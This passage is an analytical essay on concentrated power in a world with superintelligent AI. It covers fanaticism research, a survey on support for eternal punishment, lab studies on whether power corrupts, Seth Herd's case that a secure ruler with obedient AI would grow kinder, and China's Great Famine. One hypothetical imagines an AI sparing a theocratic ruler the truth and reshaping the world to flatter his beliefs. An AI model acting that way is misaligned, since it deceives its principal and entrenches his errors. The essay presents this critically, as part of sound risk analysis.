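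An engineer who refuses an illegal order needs a conviction that her boss cannot talk her out of, but a ruler with the same kind of conviction may refuse to accept a vote he has lost. Conviction alone does not make a belief system self-justifying, because someone can be certain that torture is wrong without thinking that she should govern or that everyone who disagrees with her is lying.

Fanaticism goes much further. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and others, defines it by three traits. Fanatics are absolutely certain, usually because they think they have found an infallible authority. Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and the Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. Fanatics also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and they will use any means to win. Most people have a little of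 each trait, and the worst danger comes from people who have a lot of all three. In the paper's example, a "Bayesian Nazi" would hold Nazi views without being certain of them, so evidence might still change his mind.

A self-justifying ideology doesn't require its believers to hate or hurt their critics. An official who thinks his critics are merely badly informed may receive them politely for years and ignore everything they say.

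### Counting atrocities

Althaus and his co-authors compiled a list of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these events killed about 266 million people, and the ten deadliest accounted for 181 million, or 68 per cent. The researchers judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of those ten, meaning that it was at least among the handful of most important causes. One of the eight is the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to cleanse the world of demons and more than 20 million people died. The other two are Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between great powers.

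They also classified every event with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of regime. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69 per cent) and clearly non-fanatical ones for 40 million (16 per cent). Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60 per cent, other authoritarian regimes for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

Almost 80 per cent of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes, so it is hard to separate the effects of the beliefs from those of unchecked power. The researchers argue that the beliefs came first. Hitler set out his racial theories and enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf* years before he took office, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. This is good evidence about those two men but weaker evidence of how often violent creeds lead to atrocities, because most people who hold such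 creeds never get the chance to act on them.

The list covers only intentional killing because the researchers want to know what people value for its own sake, which they expect to matter more as technology reduces accidents and disease. They left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, because they attributed it to deluded farming theory. They also left out famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. But they included the Soviet famine in Ukraine because they believed Stalin deliberately made it worse, a view that Kotkin and Suny reject. The omissions matter a great deal when deciding whether to trust a well-meaning ruler, because unintended famine is the kind of disaster such a ruler might cause.

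### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors worry that fanatics with advanced AI might want to make their enemies suffer forever, not just kill them, and ran a survey to find out how many people support the idea. They recruited 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed attention checks and other tests of data quality. Participants saw three statements about creating eternal punishment. The researchers counted someone as a serious supporter of a statement only if they agreed with it, separately chose "forever" as how long the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

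| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Support for creating hell was modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The comparison between countries is unreliable. In Pakistan, 87 per cent of the sample failed the quality checks. Among the remaining participants, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only about a fifth of those who agreed gave consistent answers to the other two questions. Online volunteers don't represent their countries, and someone who agrees quickly may mean only that evil people are very bad.

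Most of these respondents would surely recoil from running a torture chamber, but the researchers argue that powerful AI could make carrying out a wish almost as easy as answering a survey. The pilots who bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. Even if most of the answers were careless, the survey is a reason to ask what a person thinks wrongdoers deserve before giving that person great power.

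### Would fanatics change their minds?

Some people hope that whoever controls a superintelligence will use it to think carefully before doing anything irreversible. Under one proposal, an AI would serve a person's idealised wishes, which are what they would want if they knew more, reflected for longer and were more like the person they wished to be. Under another, called the long reflection, humanity as a whole would deliberate in a similar way.

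Althaus and his co-authors doubt that this would help a fanatic. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the whole truth would consider it heresy to change his mind, and the person he wishes to be may be even more zealous than he is now. Fanatics also sometimes try to change the world to match their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

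The researchers then imagine a theocratic ruler who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who gains control of superintelligent AI in 2040. To correct him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had mostly been right. An AI that cared about his happiness might spare him this and instead rearrange the world to suit his beliefs.

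The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that a terrorist group able to build a superintelligence that obeyed it might need so much intellectual humility along the way that it would see the danger of giving the machine a fixed list of commandments. But the group could steal the technology instead. Research cited in the same essay gives better reason for hope. Conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. Althaus and his co-authors also think that many fanatics are capable of reform.

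The pessimistic argument is partly true by definition, because a person who could never doubt his creed would keep it. Nobody knows how many real people are like that. A fanatic would also have to agree to the reflection. He might agree if he expected it to prove him right, but if he controlled the AI, he could end the reflection as soon as it began to cast doubt on his creed.

### Conquest without fanaticism

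Critics of the fanaticism study say it attributes harm to beliefs when the real cause was unequal power. The Mongols wanted an empire and had a better way of fighting. European colonisers had better weapons than the people whose land they took, and would probably have taken it whatever they believed. On this view, ideology has little influence on what powerful groups do, and they would harm just as many people without it.

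The study omits some of the best evidence for this objection because it starts in 1800. The Mongol conquests happened well before then, as did most of the deaths in the Atlantic and Islamic slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Defenders of the study can point out that wars between states were rare between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival. But that is only one case, and American presidents still faced elections and courts.

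Unequal power explains how the Mongols could conquer so much, but not why they thought they were entitled to it. Genghis Khan may have come to believe that Heaven had given him a right to rule the world, and he treated people who denied that right as enemies. If so, he had a self-justifying ideology. But he was not much of a fanatic, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

### How much the study's judgements matter

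The fanaticism researchers, who say they aren't historians, classified the atrocities themselves, and some of their choices affect the result. For example, they split the Second World War into three entries. If they had adjusted death tolls for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten, and fanaticism would have been a major driver of seven atrocities instead of eight. But the main finding doesn't depend on borderline cases. The Second World War, the regimes of Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion together killed more than 100 million people, and few historians would deny that ideology played a large part in all of them.

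The economist Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, found support for a similar conclusion in data from 1800 to 2020. Religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, and religion mattered more than ethnicity. But Eswaran's model starts with the desire for territory and then adds identity, so his results fit the critics' view that desire drives the violence nearly as well as the view that belief does.

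Scholars of mass killing also disagree about the role of ideology. According to Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), sceptics think that few perpetrators are deeply committed to a creed, and that war and upheaval produce both the radical ideas and the killing, while others blame utopian goals and extraordinary hatreds. Leader Maynard rejects both views. He thinks mass killing always has an ideological side, but that the ideas involved are mostly extreme versions of ordinary thinking about war, crime and national security.

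According to Leader Maynard, the leaders and supporters of mass killing portray their victims as threats, as guilty of serious crimes, and as outsiders to the community. They describe the violence as tough and dutiful, promise great benefits from it, and insist that there is no real alternative. A person can believe all of this without aiming for a perfect society. If Leader Maynard is right, people who watch only for utopians will miss level-headed officials who say they have no choice.

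### Killing in the name of freedom

In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed between 500,000 and a million people they accused of communism. The United States and other Western governments encouraged the killing and supplied intelligence, while presenting themselves as defenders of liberty. The massacres helped bring General Suharto to power, which he held until 1998. Critics of the fanaticism study, which proposes classical liberalism as a remedy for fanaticism, say the killings show that confident, modern and apparently reasonable creeds can also be used to justify mass murder.

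Liberals can say that the Western officials involved were fanatical anti-communists who betrayed liberal principles, but communists have often said that Stalin betrayed communist ones. Someone who treats every liberal crime as a betrayal of liberalism and every communist crime as typical of communism can never conclude that liberalism is worse.

A better answer compares how each creed's followers are supposed to use power. Leninists deliberately gave all power to one party and removed the courts and newspapers that might have restrained it. Liberal governments often had to hide what they were doing from their own legislatures, and the United States later declassified documents that historians now use to condemn its actions. This difference is real, but the disclosures came too late for the Indonesians who died. The restraint also came from institutions, and a liberal who escaped them would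 be restrained only by his own beliefs.

Belief systems that give great weight to the distant future carry a similar risk. Someone certain that an action will benefit trillions of future people can justify almost any harm to people alive now. Althaus and his co-authors are sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many followers in AI research, but they acknowledge that it might become fanatical.

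### Four cases

Maximilien Robespierre, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and Martin Luther King were all called extremists, and each thought his cause mattered more than almost anything else. A fourth, hypothetical case is an AI company founder who says, "We must build it because others would be worse."

| | Sees his cause as a supreme good | Thinks it requires his own power | Treats opposition as proof | Will use any means |
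|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robespierre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garrison | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| King | Yes | No | No | No |
| The founder | Probably | Yes | Depends on his replies | No sign of it |

Robespierre argued against the death penalty in 1791. By 1794 he was a leading member of the committee that governed revolutionary France, and he told the national assembly that anyone who trembled at that moment was guilty. Under that rule, fear of the government was evidence of guilt. In June his allies passed a law that denied defendants a lawyer. He may well have been sincere when he said that forgiving the oppressors of humanity was cruelty.

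Garrison sounded almost as uncompromising. In 1854 he publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution because it protected slavery, and he could be savage about churchmen who wanted to go more slowly. But he rejected violence and wanted no office. In 1865, as slavery was ending, he proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society and closed his own newspaper. Few people with a self-justifying ideology ever decide they are no longer needed. Still, a good cause doesn't prevent fanaticism. John Brown, another abolitionist, was right about slavery but came closer to being a fanatic. In 1856 he led a party that dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them.

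King's views were radical for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence. His 1963 letter from Birmingham jail was a reply to eight clergymen who had criticised his protests, whom he called "men of genuine good will". He also wrote that a campaign should begin by collecting facts to determine whether an injustice existed, and that anyone who broke an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. He was as certain as Robespierre that his cause was just, but he gave his opponents ways to show he was wrong and left them able to punish him.

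The founder's statement already contains the claim that he needs power. His argument compares him with his rivals, so facts about them could refute it. If a competitor adopted stricter safety rules than his, he could admit that he no longer needs to be ahead, or he could say that the competitor is pretending. If governments offered a treaty requiring every company to stop building, he could support it, or he could say that only naive people trust treaties. Either suspicion might be correct in a given case. But if he always finds a reason to keep building, he has a self-justifying ideology, and he could have it without hating anyone or wanting to hurt them.

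## Whether holding power changes a person's values

Someone with good values who isn't ideological might still become worse after years in power. Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, gave the most famous warning about this in a letter of April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was writing about popes who had heretics tortured and burned, and who may well have believed they were saving souls.

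Acton was writing to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who had just published two more volumes of his history of the papacy. Creighton wrote in his preface, which *Acton, Creighton, and Lea* (Fish, 1947) quotes at length, that historians should not look down on the leading figures of the past. Acton replied, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built the Inquisition, with its own courts, officials and laws, and that neither their rank nor the era they lived in excused them. Creighton wanted to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong, but Acton thought historians should presume wrongdoing, and more strongly the more power a person had held, because no court could try such people while they lived.

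Creighton replied that men who conscientiously thought heresy a crime had perhaps made only an "intellectual mistake". He wrote that they were men like himself, sorely tempted by power and hampered by their positions. The American historian Henry Charles Lea traced persecution to doctrine. According to Fish, Lea argued that anyone who firmly believed there was no salvation outside the Church would think it merciful to destroy heretics. If so, power may have let the popes act on beliefs that many parish priests shared, without changing the popes' values. Acton objected that the Church had not always persecuted, so its beliefs could not be the whole explanation.

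Acton's letter also makes a rarely quoted claim, that great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have influence without authority. He thought both that bad people rise to power and that authority makes them worse. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text reproduced by the online library Eliohs, noticed that the famous maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him, because if power corrupts whoever holds it, part of the blame belongs to the office.

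### Selection, corruption and amplification

Powerful people might behave badly for at least three reasons. One is selection, where worse people are more likely to seek power or are better at winning it. Another is corruption, where holding power makes people worse. The third is amplification, where power lets people act on what they already wanted, so kind people do more good and cruel people do more harm.

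The best way to choose a power-holder depends on which explanation is right. If selection were the only cause, a careful search could find a safe ruler, and even a lottery would do better than a contest. Corruption would make the search less useful, because the chosen person's values would change over their years in power. Amplification would make it more important, since a fault that is minor in a private citizen could be disastrous in a ruler.

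A long list of cruel kings is consistent with corruption, amplification and selection. The cleanest way to separate them is to assign power at random, so that the people who get it are no worse on average than those who don't. If most of them then behave worse, that suggests corruption. If some behave better and others worse, depending on their character, that suggests amplification, and the average may hardly change. Testing selection requires a different study, which would measure people before they sought office and compare the winners with the losers and with people who never sought it.

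Even a randomised test mostly measures behaviour, and a person's behaviour can get worse without any change in their values if they never had the chance to act on those values before.

### Paid games with real power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave randomly chosen students real power over other students' money. In their first study, 162 of the 478 business students at a Swiss university became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay for himself and his followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. He could instead give up 10 points to raise a follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points and cost his followers 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra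 150 points and cost their followers 180.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 445 business students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2021). The table shows how often leaders in each study took extra money at their followers' expense.

| Leader's power | Swiss study (estimated) | Later study (actual) |
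|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Adding the fourth option increased taking in both studies, but adding followers increased it only in the Swiss one. Even there, having more followers may have made taking seem less harmful, because under the 50-point option a single follower lost 60 points, while each of three followers lost only 20. The more reliable finding is that people take more when they are offered more. This is partly ordinary temptation, but concentrated control over an economy would be a larger temptation than anyone has faced before.

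The second Swiss study tested whether people keep to standards they have endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3 per cent picked the option that took money from followers, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. Then 168 students led for fifteen rounds. A randomly chosen 72 of them were given two more followers after the fifth round and access to the most lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

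Bendahan and colleagues had also measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Honest students took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. Power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone, though it also affected those with low testosterone. The size of the payout again seems to have mattered most. Among leaders who were gaining power, the estimated probability of taking the money in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when they got more followers, though that rise could be random. It then rose to 39 per cent when the largest payout appeared.

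More than half of the leaders with only one follower also broke the standard they had endorsed. So what people sincerely said a leader should do was a poor guide to what they did as leaders, and a worse one as their power grew.

Giurge and colleagues also tested whether power changed how leaders thought. After learning how much power they would have, but before using it, leaders considered three dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The researchers scored how much weight each leader gave to principles like justice and the common good, rather than to personal advantage, other people's approval or existing rules. The average score was 39 out of 100. Having three followers instead of one lowered the score by 6.6 points, about half the typical spread between people.

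This result, which appeared within minutes, is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a change in values. But the leaders with more followers did not take more money. The extra payout option raised the share of leaders who took money from 25 to 51 per cent, but it did not affect their moral reasoning. The evidence that worse reasoning led to worse conduct was only suggestive, and it disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

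### Moral identity and helpfulness

Other research better fits the view that power amplifies the values a person already has. DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), studied moral identity, which is how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour among people with a strong one. Power also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more likely to notice the moral side of a decision, and those with a weak one less likely.

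This finding is encouraging for anyone seeking a trustworthy power-holder, but it is hard to reconcile with the Swiss result on honesty. The two studies measured different traits, and the Swiss study, with 168 leaders, could easily have missed a modest protective effect. DeCelles and colleagues also measured selfishness, which is only one cause of harm. If power had made Himmler less selfish, he would have been just as dangerous and might have carried out his work more diligently.

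*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on helping, giving and cooperating. But the effect differed greatly between situations. Power increased these behaviours by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, when other people could see them. It appeared to reduce them when nobody could, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Power also increased helping when the request appealed to the helper's own interests.

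These comparisons rest on only ten results for visible behaviour and thirteen for hidden behaviour, and several entries in the published list of studies give an effect and a margin of error that contradict each other. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) also reports a contrary result, that power encouraged helping when it could not improve the helper's standing. But if Zhu and colleagues are right about visibility, a power-holder's public generosity is weak evidence of how he behaves in private.

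The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), combined 1,712 results from 269,534 participants. It tested a theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. The evidence supported the theory, and power seemed to have its effects largely by changing people's mood. The review did not cover whether powerful people behave more or less morally. But less restraint is roughly what amplification predicts, since unrestrained people do more of what they already want to do.

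Having authority may also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 results and distinguished holding a powerful position from feeling powerful. Holding a powerful position made people feel powerful, which reduced their restraint, but it also directly increased their restraint. Perhaps people in real positions are more careful because they know that others depend on them and that someone may hold them to account. Concentrated control would remove that accountability.

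### From students to rulers

The experiments show that a small amount of randomly assigned power can change behaviour, and that people often break standards they have just endorsed. They can't show how twenty years of ruling a country changes someone. Leaders in the Swiss games ruled a few strangers for a short time and each earned between about 12 and 98 dollars. Nobody flattered them, threatened to overthrow them, or taught them that they deserved the money.

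The effect on rulers could be larger, because rulers have more to gain and enough time for exceptions to become habits. It could also be smaller, because the harm is more serious, and many students who would take a few francs from a stranger would never take a village's grain. The experiments also don't test what kind of people gain power, since the researchers chose the leaders by lot. Acton's claim about great men therefore remains untested, and it matters at least as much as his claim about power.

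### Herd's case for secure power

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2026 that Acton's maxim would be wrong about a ruler with truly absolute power. He accepts that power and cruelty have usually gone together, but he thinks competition for power caused the cruelty, and that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would probably become a better person over time.

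Herd begins with the reasons past rulers behaved badly. A king who lost his throne could expect to die, perhaps under torture, and his family might die with him. Rulers also needed other people's labour and land. Herd's main example is imperial Russia. He says most landowners exploited their serfs for money, few did so from sadism, and some of the worst treatment came when a landowner faced ruin. Herd says he learned about the period by asking AI models, so the example illustrates his theory but is limited evidence for it. He also blames incompetence for most deaths under dictators. An example of such incompetence is the Soviet party chief in Ryazan who promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

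A ruler with secure control of a superintelligence would have no enemies to fear and no need for anyone's labour. He could make everyone on Earth richer than a king by asking it to, at almost no cost to himself. Herd therefore thinks a little goodwill would be enough to make the ruler do so. Herd calls a person basically good if they wish others well more than ill, and believes the great majority of people qualify, including most of the powerful, who generally love their children and look after their pets.

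Finally, Herd thinks that character depends heavily on circumstances, so a secure and happy ruler would keep improving. The ruler would have centuries to reflect, and most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy. He might make everyone hold a weekly festival in his honour, perhaps for a thousand years, but Herd expects most rulers to end up wanting other people to be happy and free, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects.

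He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because a sadist or a psychopath might get control. He bases these estimates on general psychology and his reading about malevolent people. He says he is very uncertain and found almost no earlier analysis of the question. He would prefer to slow AI development, and recommends a single controller only because he thinks it would be safer than many.

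The two ranges add up to 100 per cent, which leaves almost no probability for futures that are neither good nor terrible, such as a comfortable world that a dull ruler never allows to change. Herd thinks a ruler would eventually tire of such a world. He also lists the risk that a basically good ruler makes a huge moral mistake and never corrects it, such as refusing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer. Anyone who accepts his figures has to believe that such uncorrected mistakes are rare too.

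### Whether cruelty comes from fear

Some of the history that Acton and Creighton argued about supports Herd, because the authorities were more tolerant when they felt safer. Acton noted that persecution eased for a couple of generations before 1542, when Rome, alarmed by the spread of Protestantism, set up a new Inquisition. In an 1895 book, which Fish summarises, Creighton argued that nations could tolerate dissent once their unity no longer depended on religion.

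But in his reply to Acton, Creighton wondered whether tolerance was a virtue or just what people settle for when no side can win. He was not sure how some freethinkers of his day would treat him if they were in the majority. If tolerance comes from a balance of forces, a ruler with no rivals has lost his main reason to be tolerant.

Herd's critics point to Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. He ruled both at the same time, but Belgians had a parliament and the Congolese had no means of stopping him. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent AI could get without forcing anyone to work. That answers the objection about Leopold, but it works less well for rulers who wanted to change people's beliefs. The popes wanted heretics to give up theirs, and Stalin wanted peasants to become socialists. No amount of wealth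 would have given them that, and a ruler today might feel the same about religion or homosexuality.

Such a ruler could be generous with material things with little sacrifice, but being tolerant would mean giving up what he cared about most. He might give every dissenter a mansion and still insist on re-educating them. Many of his subjects would think he had wronged them, even though they were rich.

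Stalin is also a difficult case for the claim that security makes rulers kinder. By 1937 he had no serious rival, yet he carried out the Great Purges. Herd could answer that Stalin never felt safe, since any bodyguard might have killed him. But by that reasoning, no ruler in history has been secure enough to test the theory, and no cruel ruler could ever count as evidence against it. For the theory to hold, rulers would have to get worse as their power grew and then start to get better once it was complete, and nobody has observed that reversal.

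A ruler would also have to become secure before security could improve him. In the early years he would have enormous power and good reason to be afraid, the combination Herd considers most dangerous. Herd accepts that this period could be rough. But a frightened ruler would also decide during this period who may speak freely and what the AI will refuse to do, and he could make those decisions hard to reverse.

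### Status and small kindnesses

Many people in rich countries are already physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them. A ruler might likewise punish mockery long after he had stopped fearing assassination. Herd agrees that competition for approval would survive, but thinks it is much milder than the fear of death and could even help, since the simplest way to win people's approval is to improve their lives. The finding that powerful people help more when others are watching offers some support for this view. But a ruler who controlled what people saw and read could get their approval with less effort, and Herd concedes that a ruler might use AI to make everyone admire him.

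Evidence on wealth and generosity is mildly encouraging. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. We would expect this from Herd's argument if comfort makes kindness easier. But the effect is small, and wealth is not the same as power over others.

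In the game that Giurge and colleagues ran, a leader could give up half a euro from a payment of eleven euros to give each follower an extra euro. Of the 149 leaders, 57 did so, 36 left the payments unchanged and 56 took money from their followers. Generosity was common, but most leaders did not give even when it cost them so little. Herd's critics similarly argue that rich countries could reduce homelessness at little cost if people cared enough. Herd answers that a tiny share of an enormously larger economy would still be more than anyone has now. That is plausible for food and housing, provided the ruler gives something at all.

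### Whether comfort improves people

Critics also doubt that an easy life would make a ruler wiser. People often change their moral views because something unpleasant forces them to, as the First World War did to Wilfred Owen. A ruler who could remove every discomfort might never be forced to change this way. One critic imagines giving unlimited power to a three-year-old, who then faces no difficulty unless he asks for it. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself. An adult would start with more sense, but could also spend centuries on amusements.

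Herd answers that the ruler does not need to improve. If he wishes people even slightly more good than harm, he only has to tell the AI to make their lives better. This may be true, but then the outcome depends on the goodwill the ruler already has, and therefore on who gets power. The theory's most distinctive claim, that secure power purifies people, adds little.

Having centuries to reflect may also help a ruler less than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that he sincerely asks the AI to help him become wiser, and a 1 per cent chance that he permanently closes his mind, for example by altering his own personality or ordering the AI never to contradict him. If he lives long enough, one of these will almost certainly happen, but the chance that the request for help comes first is only about two in three, whether he lives a thousand years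 or a million. Extra time makes a good outcome likely only if he is much more likely each year to ask for that help than to close his mind. Whether an honest AI adviser would change these odds is a separate question about how rulers correct their mistakes.

### Who wins the contest

All of this assumes a fairly ordinary person in charge, but a contest for absolute power is unlikely to produce one. Herd accepts that competition favours bad people and makes them worse, though he thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average. He also points out that people often rise because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. That is true of many careers, and it does limit open brutality. But manipulative people can be good at seeming trustworthy, and a leader with obedient AI systems would need fewer people's trust.

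A modest advantage at each stage of a career can add up. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would be sadistic rulers, which Herd considers too high for humanity as a whole, and that each stage doubles their odds of advancing relative to everyone else. After four stages they would make up about 14 per cent of the remaining candidates, above Herd's range. If each stage raised their odds by only half, the figure would be about 5 per cent, well within it. His estimate therefore depends heavily on how strongly the contest favours ruthless people, which nobody has measured.

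The contest could also screen out the people most likely to rule well. Many decent people would refuse to seize control of the world, even without bloodshed, because they think nobody has the right to. Herd expects them to set this objection aside once a reliable AI warns them that things will go much worse if they hold back. Some might be right to act on such a warning. But those who still refuse will not rule, and anyone who takes power because of the warning has accepted that the world needs him in charge, which is one of the beliefs that make up a self-justifying ideology.

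## Honest mistakes about facts and about values

A ruler who always means well can still do great harm by being wrong. He may be wrong about facts, such as how much grain a province has harvested, or about values, such as how much the suffering of animals matters. Mistakes about grain eventually come to light, though people may starve first. But a mistake about values may never produce a warning he would recognise, especially if his subjects share the mistake.

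### What the ruler hears

Officials who owe their jobs to a ruler have good reason to tell him what he hopes to hear, and few need to lie outright. A village head rounds up a harvest figure. The county office leaves out an awkward paragraph, and the governor, who has promised a record harvest, describes the best county as typical. If each of four layers of officials passed on 70 per cent of the bad news it received, the ruler would hear about 24 per cent of it. The ruler's kindness would help only a little, because the village head fears the county office and has never met the ruler.

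The worst famine in history followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1958, to industrialise China quickly. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the country had enough food to prevent the famine. Even after the state had taken its share, the countryside held on average almost three times the calories people needed to stay alive. Death rates were also higher in regions that grew more grain per person, a pattern the economists found only in the famine years.

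They trace this pattern to the way the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota at the start of the year, based on past harvests. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so quotas usually rested on figures at least two years old. In 1959 grain production per person fell by about 15 per cent, and the most productive regions lost the most grain, but the state did not lower the quotas to match.

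Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of grain. In one year out of five, both harvests fall by a fifth. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, so it sets fixed quotas that should give each place about 134 tons.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
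| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, region A goes hungry even though the country has grown 336 tons and needs only 300. The government in this example is neither greedy nor cruel, but it cannot change the quotas in time.

The government fixed quotas in advance partly because local leaders lied about their harvests. Some understated the harvest so that their villagers could eat more or so that they could sell the difference, while others overstated it to win promotion. Quotas that didn't depend on the latest reports gave both groups less to gain from lying, but they also didn't adjust when leaders truthfully reported a disaster. Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. This is a rough calculation,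 based on harvests that they partly reconstructed from weather, land and population because they distrusted the official figures. Mistaken farming policies helped to shrink the harvest, but in their data these policies explain little of why some regions suffered more than others.

In 1957 Mao himself warned party members not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. But that year's purges sent many capable officials, including statisticians, to re-education, and Mao cut meetings of the party's top committee from two a week to six a year. At a leadership meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine. Many of his colleagues did not believe him, and argued that if harvests had fallen, local officials must have been lax in enforcing the collective system. Mao dismissed Peng soon afterwards, which showed other officials that they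 could be punished for candour. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims had already died.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press do not have famines, because newspapers report hunger and governments want to win the next election. Since independence, India has had no famine on the scale of China's. But Sen pointed out that everyday poverty in India killed more people over the decades than China's famine did. Elections and newspapers seem better at drawing a government's attention to sudden disasters than to chronic poverty.

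### Plans that leave out local knowledge

Some grand plans would have failed even with accurate statistics. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many schemes to improve people's lives had ended badly. Governments simplify the societies they rule so that officials can count and tax them, for example by standardising land plots and village layouts. The simplified picture omits much of what local people know from experience, such as which field floods in April. Scott thought such simplification became disastrous when it was combined with great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

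One of his cases involves a ruler whose intentions were close to consistently good. Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water. Few moved voluntarily, so from 1973 officials moved millions, often by force. Planners preferred sites along main roads, which left many farmers far from their fields or on poor soil. Harvests fell, although drought was partly to blame. The farmers could have told Nyerere what was wrong with the sites.

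Scott chose schemes that had failed, so his book cannot show how often central planning fails. Centrally run vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox. Meng and colleagues mention that the Chinese government's earlier public health measures helped to keep infectious disease low during the famine. Central plans probably work best when one remedy suits everybody and planners can quickly see whether it has worked, as with a vaccine. Neither condition holds for a plan for how everyone should farm or bring up children.

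### Economic results under unconstrained leaders

If one person's judgement matters more when nobody can overrule it, countries with unconstrained leaders should do unusually well under some leaders and unusually badly under others. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested this by studying leaders who died in office. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

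Good autocrats are nevertheless hard to identify. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, and found few whose effect they could distinguish from chance. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a clear effect. Average growth during a leader's time in office, the figure that admirers usually quote, was a nearly useless guide to the leader's contribution. In *Shrinking dictators* (2017), Pennings adds that less celebrated leaders regularly outrank the famous "benevolent autocrats", and that the ranking often changes with a different set of growth figures.

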